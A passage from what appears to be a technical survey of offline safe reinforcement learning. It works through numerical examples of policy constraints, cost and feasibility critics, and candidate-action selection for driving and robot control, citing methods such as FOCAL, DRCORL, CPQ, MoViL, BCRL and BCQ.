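over the logged pairs, where the advantage A(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s) is the estimated gain from taking a instead of acting as usual, and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, a logged action with an advantage of 2 counts as much as 7.4 logged actions with an advantage of zero. The exponential comes from the divergence limit: the policy with the highest expected advantage within a KL limit is π_β(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/τ), rescaled to total one, with a smaller τ for a looser limit. AWR fits a network to that policy using only logged actions.

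### Matching the distribution or staying inside its support

A divergence limit keeps the new policy's probabilities similar to the behaviour policy's, so a good action that was rare in the log has to stay fairly rare. A support constraint is looser. It rules out actions that the behaviour policy would hardly ever take, and lets the learner choose freely among the rest.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put both on one scale. Their optimal policy is proportional to

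exp(Q(s, a)/τ) · π_β(a|s)^k

where k controls how much the logged frequencies matter. Suppose that the logged drivers took one action 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that the rare action has an estimated value 2 points higher. With τ = 1, the new policy takes the rare action this often:

| k | Type of constraint | Probability of the rare action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | 88% |
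| 0.5 | Between support and density | 51% |
| 1 | Density (KL limit) | 13% |
| 2 | Towards imitation | 0.3% |

If the rare action really is better, the support constraint yields most of the improvement and the KL limit yields little. But the support constraint does the most damage if the action's value is an overestimate from a handful of examples. In the last row, the policy takes the rare action less often than the drivers did, which is odd for a method that Han and colleagues class as imitation. Large values of k exaggerate whatever was most common in the log. Their algorithm raises k during training when the policy's actions become too improbable under a model of the behaviour policy, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

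*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues against density limits by bounding the new policy's return. If the new policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy is at most 2ε, its return exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most 2R_max√ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward. This limits improvement in principle, but the bound is far too loose to matter at ordinary settings. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows an improvement of 2,000, even though no policy can have a return above 100. The table above is better evidence that density limits hold a policy back.

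Support constraints are hard to apply to continuous actions. The support is the set of actions whose density under π_β exceeds some threshold, so the learner needs an accurate model of that density. Mao and colleagues avoid needing this model by allowing any action within a certain distance of a logged one. They set this distance by multiplying a base radius by exp(−αA(s, a)), where α controls how strongly the advantage counts. With a base radius of 0.1 and α = 1, a logged action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of 0.04, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.27. The search is therefore widest around the logged actions that most need improving. This makes sense for reward, but their method has no cost critic, and actions near a bad driving decision may be dangerous.

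Staying inside the support may also not be enough for stable training. *LASER* (2026) argues this for policies built on generative models and adds an explicit bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's actions are.

### FOCAL's loss and its distance bound

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, applies the TD3+BC loss to a generative policy, a conditional variational autoencoder. This consists of two networks. The encoder turns a state and a logged action into a random list of numbers z, and the decoder turns the state and z back into an action â. In states that the feasibility critic rates as safe, training minimises

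‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â)

and in states that it rates as unsafe, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â)

Another term keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal, so that the agent can sample z when it acts. Each logged transition uses the gradient of only one critic, so nobody has to choose how to weight reward against safety. FOCAL also discards some transitions, including those where the state looks safe but the logged action looks unsafe, so it doesn't imitate avoidable mistakes that its critic can detect.

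The loss limits how far training can pull an action from the log. Suppose that Q_r is L-Lipschitz in the action, which means that moving the action by some distance changes Q_r by at most L times that distance. At an optimum inside the allowed range of actions, the gradient of the first loss is zero:

−2(a − â) − λ_r ∇Q_r(s, â) = 0

Rearranging gives

â = a + (λ_r/2) ∇Q_r(s, â)

The length of the gradient ∇Q_r is at most L, so

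‖â − a‖ ≤ λ_r L/2

The same argument gives λ_h L_h/2 for the second loss, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the feasibility critic.

FOCAL sets λ_r to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q_r in the current batch. If that average is 50, then λ_r = 0.05. With L = 4, the target lies within 0.1 of the logged action, so a logged steering value of 0.10 can become anything from 0 to 0.20. With L = 20, the limit is 0.5, a quarter of the whole range from full left to full right. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change these limits, because L and the average grow by the same factor. But training doesn't limit L, so the bound becomes looser when the critic is less smooth.

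Staying close to a safe action doesn't ensure safety either. The target's feasibility score can exceed the logged action's by up to λ_r L L_h/2, and the feasibility critic can be steep near a boundary. If it rises from −1 (safe) to 25 (a violation) over half a unit of steering, L_h is about 52, and a shift of 0.1 can add 5.2 to the score. The critic could then score the target for a safe logged action as a violation, and the loss for safe states has no term to prevent this.

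Keswani and colleagues state that the bound covers the training targets, not the actions the agent decodes at deployment. Because a single decoder serves every state, it only approximates each target. The source of z also differs. During training, z comes from an encoder given the logged action, whereas the deployed agent draws z at random and uses the critics to filter the resulting candidates.

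### How critic errors reach the policy

FISOR and several other offline safety methods extract their policies with weighted regression. Keswani and colleagues chose the direct gradient because it is less sensitive to mistakes in the critic. In AWR, an error in the estimated advantage multiplies a logged action's weight by exp(error/τ). The table shows the effect on the weight when the errors are normally distributed around zero and the correct weight is 1.

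| Standard deviation of error ÷ τ | Average weight | Standard deviation of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 54.1 |

Doubling the error from the second row to the third multiplies the weight's variance by more than 600. A few overestimated actions can then dominate the update.

With a direct gradient, the critic's error enters the update additively instead of through an exponential. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of the update is at most λ_r² · F · (variance of the critic's error), where F measures how strongly changes in the policy's network affect its actions, so doubling the standard deviation of the error quadruples the bound. An error that is the same for all nearby actions has no effect, because it doesn't change the critic's slope.

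This comparison is too favourable to the direct gradient in some ways. It analyses AWR without the cap on weights that practical versions use. A cap limits the variance but introduces a bias, because with a maximum weight of 100, all actions with advantages above 4.6τ get the same weight. The linear bound also assumes random noise in the decoder and grows as that noise shrinks, whereas FOCAL's training loss uses the decoder's output without noise. Finally, AWR needs the critic's values only at logged actions, while the direct gradient needs the critic's slope, which is hard to estimate from a log with one action per state.

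An experiment is therefore more informative than the theorem. Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's gradient terms with capped AWR and left the critics, the discarding of transitions and the deployment rule unchanged. They compared the two versions on AntVelocity, in which a four-legged robot incurs a cost for moving too fast, and DroneCircle, in which a drone follows a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. On both tasks, the AWR version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while the gradient version's cost stayed below it. This matters offline because nobody can test the policy during training to choose when to stop. The evidence is thin, with three training runs on each of two tasks, and it does not show that the exponential caused the difference.

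Work on reward alone gives broader support. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues compared ways of turning the same critics into policies. A critic gradient with a cloning term matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. They tuned each method separately for each setting, which an offline user generally can't do. FOCAL, however, used the same hyperparameters on every task.

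### Bringing cost into the loss

FOCAL divides the work between two losses. The more common approach puts reward and cost into one objective with a Lagrange multiplier:

maximise E[V_r(s)] − λ(E[V_c(s)] − d) subject to D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε

The multiplier λ tends to oscillate because it accumulates past violations. Suppose the limit is 10 and each update adds 0.01 times the excess cost to λ. If the cost stays at 30 for ten updates, λ reaches 2. When the cost falls to 10, λ stops rising but doesn't fall, so training keeps sacrificing reward to reduce cost. If the cost settles at 5, λ takes 40 updates to return to zero, at which point the penalty vanishes and the cost climbs again.

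PID control, a remedy from control engineering, adds one term proportional to the current excess and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. The proportional term falls to zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit. In offline training, λ responds to an estimated cost, so a critic that underestimates cost also keeps λ too low, and PID control can't solve this problem.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, offer PID control as an option but mainly use a different rule. Their method, DRCORL, starts by training a diffusion model on the log. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples, and this teaches it the score, which is the direction in which an action must move to become more likely under the behaviour policy. DRCORL then trains a small, fast policy network, using the score as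 the pull towards the log. The policy's actions move along

- ∇Q_r + w · score, to raise reward
- −∇Q_c + w · score, to reduce cost

where w is the strength of the pull. The deployed agent doesn't need the slow diffusion model.

The score is useful when logged drivers disagree. Suppose half passed an obstacle by steering at −0.5 and half at 0.5. The squared-error term in TD3+BC is smallest at zero, which sends the car into the obstacle. Zero is improbable under the log, so the score pushes the policy towards −0.5 or 0.5.

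DRCORL chooses between the two directions by comparing a cautious cost estimate, taken from several cost critics, with the cost limit. It follows the reward direction when the estimate is below a band around the limit, and the cost direction when the estimate is above that band. The band initially extends 20% either side of the limit and shrinks to nothing during training. Inside the band, DRCORL averages the two directions if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Otherwise, it removes from each direction the part that opposes the other before averaging them.

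For example, let the direction that raises estimated reward be (3, 0) and the direction that lowers estimated cost be (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (1.2, 0.4), which has a negative inner product with the cost direction, so a small step along it would increase estimated cost. Removing the conflicting parts gives (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8), with an average of (0.96, 1.12). A small step in that direction raises the critics' estimate of reward and lowers their estimate of cost, though real outcomes may differ. The rule thus prevents a large reward gradient from overriding a small cost gradient.

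On four simulated robots with speed limits, DRCORL kept the average cost between 0 and 0.89 times the limit, while plain imitation of the log produced average costs of 4.4 to 19 times the limit. Guo and colleagues did not test the gradient rule separately from the diffusion penalty, so either could be responsible for the result. Their convergence theorem omits the penalty and assumes finite sets of states and actions.

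Some logs contain neither rewards nor costs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, assume a large collection of successful trajectories, some safe and some not, and a small set of examples of what to avoid, such as drives that ran red lights. They train a cost model to give the bad examples higher totals than the rest, train a cost critic on its output, and then minimise

−log π(a|s) + α Q_c(s, π(s))

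OSIL's structure resembles that of TD3+BC, but OSIL relies on imitation for good performance and on the critic for safety. The weight α is a constant divided by the average of exp(Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, π(s))). If the predicted cost of each policy action is 1 point higher than that of the logged action, α is 2.7 times the constant, and if it is 1 point lower, α is 0.37 times the constant. Because α depends on this comparison and not on a cost limit, OSIL is designed to be safer than its data but not to reach a particular level of safety.

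In tests on six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a method that had access to the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of bad examples from 5 to 50 on only one task, and OSIL did worse there with fewer. They say a key limitation is that OSIL needs many high-return trajectories.

### When the logged behaviour is unsafe

One objection to all these penalties is that a policy kept close to an unsafe one will also be unsafe, and the mathematics supports this. Guo and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most the behaviour policy's cost plus a term proportional to √ε/(1 − γ)², and conclude that the new policy is at least as safe as the behaviour policy. But with γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and a divergence of 0.01, the added term is about 1,400 even without the part that depends on advantages, while the discounted cost can't exceed 100.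 Even if the term were zero, the bound would only guarantee that the new policy is no more dangerous than the old one. DRCORL's low costs must therefore come from its cost critics, which moved the policy well away from the average behaviour in the log.

One approach is to clone only safe trajectories, as Wang and Zhang do, so that the policy stays close to those rather than to all the logged data. Keswani and colleagues tried a related filter for three robots with a cost limit of 10, retraining FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost.

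| Task | Average cost of retained trajectories | Return with all data | Return with filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 18.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

FOCAL's cost was zero on all three tasks, with or without the filter, although even the safest fifth of each log exceeded the limit on average and fewer than 3% of the trajectories had zero cost. A filter can only select from what the log contains, and here filtering greatly reduced reward on two tasks without making FOCAL, which has a working feasibility critic, any safer. Filtering makes more sense for a policy that will supply the default action, because there may be no critic to correct it.

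Another answer is to keep all the data but weight the logged actions differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, address logs from several policies that recommend incompatible actions. Their method, AWC (adaptive weighted constraint), works as follows:

1. Give each logged action the weight 1/(‖π(s) − a‖² + a small constant), so that actions near the current policy count most.
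2. Rescale the weights to total one, and drop actions whose weight is below a threshold.
3. Train a second network to output the weighted geometric median of the remaining actions, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to them.
4. Train the policy with the TD3+BC loss, using the second network's output in place of the logged action.

Suppose the logged steering values are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and the current policy steers at 0.4. The rescaled weights are about 1%, 79% and 20%. A threshold of 5% removes the first action, and the weighted median of the other two is 0.5. Ordinary squared error would pull the policy towards the average of all three, 0.2, which none of the drivers chose. Taken literally, the weights have no effect in a state that occurs only once in the log, since its single action gets all the weight. Chen and colleagues train the second network on batches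 of data but don't explain in their short paper how the weights work there.

AWC had the highest score on five of nine standard robot tasks and beat TD3+BC on all nine. The largest gain was on a mixed-quality log for Hopper, from 60.9 to 102.1. However, these tasks have no safety cost, and the weights depend only on distance from the current policy. If that policy is close to the behaviour of the reckless drivers in the log, AWC will discard the careful drivers' data. Using AWC for safety would require weights that also depend on estimated cost, which Chen and colleagues did not try.

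## Learning the value and cost estimates that judge an action

Staying close to the logged behaviour cannot by itself make a policy safer than the log, so any gain in safety must come from the critics. The reward critic ranks actions, while the cost critic measures each action against a fixed limit. Adding 50 to every reward estimate Q_r in a state leaves the ranking unchanged, but subtracting 5 from every cost estimate Q_c when the limit is 10 lets through actions with a true cost of 15. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that errors in the reward critic are harmless if it still ranks actions correctly, but that a cost critic that underestimates can make the policy unsafe.

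Errors in the reward critic matter somewhat more than this suggests. Extrapolation errors differ from action to action, so they change how actions rank, as they did with the hard shoulder in the earlier driving example. The scale of Q_r also matters in methods that maximise Q_r − λQ_c, where doubling every Q_r has the same effect as halving λ. Still, for doubtful actions, reward estimates should err low and cost estimates should err high.

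### Why cost estimates come out too low

An agent that looks for a safe action looks for a low Q_c. If the estimates Q̂_c are noisy but right on average, then

E[min Q̂_c(s, a)] ≤ min E[Q̂_c(s, a)]

with both minimums taken over actions. This is the mirror image of the rule that inflates the highest reward estimate. Suppose that a state offers ten actions, each with a true cost of 12, and that the limit is 10. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of the ten estimates averages 8.9. In 82% of cases at least one action appears to be within the limit, although none is.

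Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If every backup underestimates the next state's cost by a further 0.1, the shortfall in Q_c grows to 0.99 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9, almost the whole limit. This can happen even if the algorithm never takes an explicit minimum, because training a policy to reduce Q_c also steers it toward actions whose cost is underestimated.

### Using several critics

A standard remedy for inflated rewards is to train two reward critics from different random starting weights and use the lower estimate in the target:

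r + γ min(Q_r1(s′, a′), Q_r2(s′, a′))

With independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the lower of two estimates averages 0.56σ below the truth. For cost, the same trick makes matters worse. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the minimum for reward but deliberately not for cost. The cautious counterpart for cost is a maximum:

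c + γ max(Q_c1(s′, a′), Q_c2(s′, a′))

In the example with ten actions, using the larger of two cost estimates for each action raises the lowest estimate from an average of 8.9 to about 10.7, which is above the limit but still below the true cost of 12. Wang and Zhang apply the same idea to the probability of staying safe by training two networks and using the lower of their two probabilities.

With more critics, the spread of their estimates can set the amount of caution. DRCORL, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses an upper confidence bound:

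Q_c^UCB(s, a) = mean of the Q_c estimates + k · their standard deviation

If five critics estimate a cost of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.41. With k = 2, the bound is 8 + 2 × 1.41 = 10.8, which exceeds a limit of 10 even though the mean does not. DRCORL averages this bound over starting states and the policy's actions before comparing it with the limit, so a high estimate in one rare state can have little effect on the result. Any ensemble can also understate its uncertainty, because networks with the same design and training data may extrapolate in the same way and produce similar wrong estimates.

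### Raising cost estimates away from the data

A different approach changes the critics' training losses. In 2023, Guan, Chen and colleagues, in *VOCE*, gave the two critics opposite penalties:

- reward loss: ½E[(Q_r − target)²] + κE[Q_r(s, ã)]
- cost loss: ½E[(Q_c − target)²] − χE[Q_c(s, ã)]

The action ã is drawn from a distribution ρ over actions that the designer distrusts, and κ and χ set the strength of the penalties. If we set the derivative of the cost loss to zero, we find that each update places Q_c above its target by χρ(a|s)/π_β(a|s). For an action that makes up 10% of ρ but only 1% of the logged actions in a state, the cost estimate is 10χ above its target.

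Guan and colleagues prove that a large enough χ makes the learned cost at least as high as the true cost. The required χ shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of logged examples of the state-action pair. The proof requires ρ to stay within the support of the behaviour policy, so it doesn't cover actions that the log never contains. The increases also accumulate through bootstrapping. If ρ equals the behaviour policy everywhere, χ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every cost estimate rises by 10. With a limit of 10, even a perfectly safe action then only just passes.

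Xu and colleagues reduce this side effect by penalising only out-of-distribution actions. Their algorithm, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), works as follows:

1. Train a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. Pass each action that the policy proposes through its encoder, and mark the action as out-of-distribution if the resulting distribution of z is too far from a standard normal.
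2. Train the cost critic on the usual squared error minus α times the average Q_c of the marked actions. Raise α until that average reaches 1.5 times the cost limit.
3. Train the reward critics on the target r + γE[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d) · Q_r(s′, a′)], where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
4. Train the policy to maximise E[1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) · Q_r(s, a)].

In the truck example, step 2 would raise the estimated cost of the hard shoulder from 5 to about 15. The shoulder would then contribute zero to the reward target, so its inflated value of 13 could not spread to earlier states. This zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If the best safe action had a value of −3, a forbidden action with a value of 0 would look better.

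### How CPQ becomes too conservative

Xu and colleagues call the resulting cost critic "distorted" because it also gives high values to logged actions near the edge of the data. In their preliminary experiments, a Lagrangian method that trained the policy directly against this critic did not work well. CPQ therefore uses the cost critic only for yes-or-no decisions.

The distortion also spreads to earlier actions. Suppose that the policy takes an out-of-distribution action in s′ with a cost estimate of 15. A harmless logged action that leads to s′ then has a cost target of 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, which is over the limit of 10. Because the estimate falls by only 1% per step, harmless actions up to 40 steps earlier can also be wrongly judged over the limit. Once the critic rejects every action in a state, the policy's objective there is zero whichever action it takes, so training can't improve the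 policy in that state.

CPQ's penalty raises the cost critic's estimates without making them more accurate, so CPQ can block harmless actions on one task and miss dangerous ones on another. Blocking harmless actions may explain its results in MetaDrive. In tests by Wang and Zhang, its average cost on the nine driving tasks was 12% of the limit, but its normalised return was negative on all nine, which means it was below the lowest return in the log. On eight simulated robot tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, its cost averaged 3.1 times the limit and reached 13.7 times on one task. Guo and colleagues found a similar split, with zero cost and a return of −1.01 on a four-legged robot but 14.7 times the allowed cost on HalfCheetah.

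Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, look ahead in the logged trajectories to decide which actions to penalise. Their feasibility score is

F(s, a) = E[max γᵗcₜ over the next H steps]

With costs of 0 or 1, a discount of 0.95 and their threshold of 0.5, an action counts as unsafe if a violation follows within 13 steps. A generative model then produces more unsafe pairs of states and actions. It also produces out-of-distribution pairs when given scores and costs outside the range in the log. Training keeps the average Q_c of all these pairs above one threshold and their average Q_r below another. The reward threshold must be less than

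[r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γ^H] / (1 − γ)

so that an unsafe action can't outrank a safe one. (The paper omits the division by 1 − γ, which its proof requires.) For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 13, this gives −14, less than any safe action can earn.

Lowering Q_r directly avoids CPQ's problem with negative rewards. But both conditions apply to averages, so individual dangerous actions can still have attractive estimates. The score also depends on what the logged driver did next. If a reckless driver changed lanes safely and crashed ten steps later through inattention, the lane change counts as unsafe, even though a careful driver would not have crashed.

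### Total cost and feasibility

A feasibility critic evaluates an action under the best possible behaviour afterwards, so it would accept that lane change. It also differs from a cost critic in measuring whether any violation is unavoidable, rather than the discounted sum of costs. Suppose that a car can no longer avoid a collision 50 steps ahead, and that the collision has a cost of 1. Then Q_c is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, well within a limit of 10, while the exact feasibility value is positive and rules the action out. The feasibility critic would also rule out one step of harmless speeding, which a limit of 10 allows.

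The training target for Q_h given earlier relies on V_h(s′), which should be the lowest Q_h over all actions in s′. Taking that minimum directly brings back the original problem, because it favours actions with estimates that are too low. FISOR replaces it with reversed expectile regression, which uses only logged actions. With u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s), it trains V_h to minimise

|τ − 1(u > 0)| · u²

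At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when Q_h is below V_h as when it is above, so V_h settles near the lowest values among the logged actions. DRCORL's reward critic uses the ordinary version of the loss, which weights errors the other way, so its value estimate settles near the highest values.

The result lies between the minimum and the average, which affects which states count as feasible. Suppose that the safe logged actions in a state have Q_h = −1 and the others have Q_h = 25. At τ = 0.9, V_h is zero or less only if at least 74% of the logged actions are safe. At τ = 0.99, the required share falls to 20%. A state with one safe action that few drivers took will therefore count as infeasible.

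Discounting causes the opposite mistake. Suppose h is −1 at every step until an unavoidable violation, where h = 25. Then V_h equals 26γᵏ − 1 at k steps before the violation. At γ = 0.99 this is negative for any k above 324, so the critic classifies those states as safe even though the violation is unavoidable.

### MoViL's layered classifiers

Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, replaces these numerical values with a series of yes-or-no questions. Let K₀ be the set of states without a cost. Each further set contains the states from which some action is certain to lead into the previous one:

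K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ {s : some action leads from s into K_k with certainty}

K₁₀ therefore contains the states from which an agent can stay safe for ten more steps. The sets shrink as k grows, and under mild conditions they converge to the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The definition has no discount, so a violation 400 steps away counts as much as one 4 steps away if there are enough layers. The benchmark experiments used between 20 and 100 layers.

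MoViL learns the sets from a log by training one classifier per layer. A logged transition is a positive example for layer k if it has no violation and its next state belongs to the previous layer's set. The loss gives positive examples more weight, and a correction fitted on held-out trajectories then converts the output back to an ordinary probability. A state stays in the set if this probability is at least 0.1, so about one in ten of the logged decisions there must be positive examples. This threshold is much lower than the 74% in the expectile example.

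Wrongly removing a state is worse than wrongly keeping it, because later layers can still remove a state but can't restore one. MoViL therefore also keeps any logged state followed by at least k steps without a violation. On the eight Bullet tasks, removing this rule raised cost and lowered reward, and removing the probability correction raised cost. The rule is sound if the same action always has the same outcome. But in random traffic, it can keep a dangerous state because one drive avoided a violation by luck. The theorem on recovering safe sets from logged data also assumes deterministic transitions.

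Wang and Zhang tested the classifiers on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. Its state has three numbers (two for position and one for heading), so they could compute a reference set of safe states on a fine grid. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 logged transitions, while FVI used the car's known equations of motion. The table gives averages over three training runs, evaluated on 60,000 states.

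| Method | Overlap with reference safe set | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Overlap is the size of the intersection of the two sets divided by the size of their union, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected states both lower it. MoViL is the most accurate by this measure, but it accepted about one unsafe state in 240. FISOR accepted none and made only the harmless error of rejecting safe states, about one in 18. MoViL's advantage is that it leaves the agent more room to act. FISOR's caution probably comes partly from the expectile. Much of the steering in the log was random, so most logged actions near the obstacle may have been bad even where a sharp turn would have worked.

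The test was also easy, because the log included many states near the obstacle and steering at both extremes, and the motion had no randomness. Nobody can measure the same errors on a task as large as MetaDrive, because no reference set exists for one. The test also covers only the state classifiers, but when MoViL acts, it uses the two networks that score individual actions, with a fallback for actions that fail the check.

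### Feasibility with a cost budget

Reachability methods normally forbid every violation. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, adapt them to a limit on total cost. They learn Q*_c(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s, and V*_c(s), its minimum over actions. An agent with remaining cost budget b may take action a only if Q*_c(s, a) ≤ b. Because Q*_c doesn't depend on the policy being trained, the cost critic doesn't have to be refitted as that policy changes, and the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

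Subtracting the cost just incurred from the budget and dividing by γ works if outcomes are certain, but can leave the agent with no allowed action if they are not. Suppose that b = 5 and that an action incurs no immediate cost but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest possible cost is 2 or one where it is 6. With γ = 0.99, Q*_c is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, so the action is allowed. The new budget is 5/0.99 = 5.05 in both states, and in the second state every action exceeds it.

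Brahmanage and Kumar use this update:

b′ = V*_c(s′) + (b − Q*_c(s, a))/γ

The new budget is 3.05 in the lucky state and 7.05 in the unlucky one, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. Any policy that follows the rule provably keeps its expected discounted cost within d, provided that some policy can meet the limit. The guarantee applies only to the average cost, because an unlucky drive gets a larger budget.

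The proof also requires exact cost values. If each estimate can fall below its Bellman target by up to e, the same argument only gives a bound of d + e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.05 per step adds 5 to the bound. Separating the cost critic from the policy makes training more stable, but it does not make underestimating cost any less dangerous.

Brahmanage and Kumar's algorithm, BCRL, trains the policy by attaching a random budget of at least Q*_c(s, a) to each logged transition. This lets it use the whole log and produce a policy that can work with different cost limits. The policy learns only from actions whose cost fits the budget, and Brahmanage and Kumar found that it needed no further penalty. In small grid worlds with random movement, a version with a known model met the cost limit and earned slightly less reward than the optimal policy.

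BCRL was also trained on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with an approach within 555 metres of another vessel counted as a cost. In simulated replays of the busiest traffic, BCRL had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached the destination 88% of the time. One competing method reduced the close-encounter rate to 11% but never reached the destination. The other vessels followed their recorded paths and could not react, so these rates may not carry over to real traffic.

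### Learning from a log without violations

Training any of these critics requires examples of failures, but some logs contain none. For example, if a human supervisor stops a robot just before each collision, the log will contain near misses but no collisions.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* fills the gap with simulated violations. The method, PROCO, works in four steps:

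1. A language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe.
2. The function must recognise every real unsafe example that the user supplies. It must also flag an acceptable share of the safe data. Otherwise, the language model tries again.
3. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the log. Starting from logged states, they simulate short sequences in which the policy's actions have added noise, and PROCO keeps the sequences that contain a violation.
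4. The feasibility critic trains on the log and these sequences. For simulated transitions, it uses the worst next state that any of the networks predicts.

The researchers removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 robot tasks, apart from 100 examples per task for checking the cost function. They then trained three existing algorithms with and without PROCO. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

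| Algorithm | Cost without PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Reward without PROCO | Reward with PROCO | Tasks safe with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 8 of 17 |

Without PROCO, FISOR was unsafe on all 17 tasks. Plain imitation of the same violation-free data had an average cost of 4.44, which supports the earlier warning against assuming that a policy cloned from safe data is safe. PROCO made all three algorithms much safer, but their reward fell by half or more. Part of that loss is unavoidable because the original policies earned some of their reward by breaking the constraint.

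The simulated violations seem to put the boundary between safe and unsafe states in roughly the right place. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when a FISOR critic trained on plentiful unsafe data classified it as unsafe. Removing the simulations or requesting a cost function without the extra margin made safety worse. Longer simulations also reduced safety on navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO still lowered cost but also lowered reward.

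## Proposing nearby actions and choosing among them

Trained critics can score any action, including actions for which their scores are worthless. An agent therefore needs a short list of actions worth scoring and a rule for choosing one. Most methods that search near a baseline at deployment use some version of this procedure:

1. Take the baseline's action for the current state as the first candidate.
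2. Copy it N − 1 times and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each copy.
3. Clip every candidate to the legal range, so that a steering value of 1.08 becomes 1.
4. Estimate each candidate's reward, and its cost or feasibility, with the critics.
5. Discard the candidates that fail a safety check.
6. Take the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward.
7. If none remains, use a fallback, usually the candidate with the lowest estimated cost.

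The procedure runs at every time step without changing any network, so a designer can adjust σ or N without retraining. Although it looks crude, drawing a few random samples near the baseline seldom produces an action far from it. A search that follows the critics' gradients instead ends up where their estimates are most favourable, which is often where they are most wrong.

As a side effect, clipping can make perturbed copies identical. If the baseline brakes at −0.95, the hardest possible braking is −1 and σ is 0.1, then clipping sets 31% of the copies to −1.

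### BCQ: samples with a bounded correction

The procedure goes back to BCQ, the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues. BCQ doesn't add noise to a single baseline action. A variational autoencoder trained on the log generates n actions of the kind that the log contains for similar states, and a second network, ξ, shifts each of them by at most Φ:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q_r, where |ξ(s, aᵢ)| ≤ Φ

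The correction lets the agent reach good actions between the samples without drawing a huge number of samples. Because training adjusts ξ to raise Q_r, the correction is more likely than random noise to lead to both real improvements and actions the critic overrates, so Φ has to be small. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the logged behavior, and as n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

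BCQ also uses candidates in training. It generates them for the next state s′ and sets the Bellman target to

r + γ maxᵢ [w · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − w) · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are two reward critics' estimates for candidate i and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the critics estimate 8 and 12 and w is 0.75, the candidate counts as 9. Disagreement between the critics therefore lowers the target. And because the maximum covers only actions that resemble logged ones, an inflated estimate for something like passing on the hard shoulder rarely enters it.

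Fujimoto and colleagues proved that restricting the agent to logged actions in a finite, deterministic environment removes extrapolation error completely, because one example of each state-action pair is enough to know its outcome. With this restriction, Q-learning produces a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from every logged state. The neural version has no such guarantee, since its candidate actions only resemble logged ones.

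In tests on simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the policy that generated the data in all four settings. One dataset contained 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Plain imitation did poorly on this dataset, while BCQ did much better than the noisy expert.

BCQ does not account for cost, however, and adding a Lagrange multiplier does not fix that. When Wang and Zhang tested this version on the nine MetaDrive tasks, it exceeded the cost limit on all of them.

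### Four ways to choose

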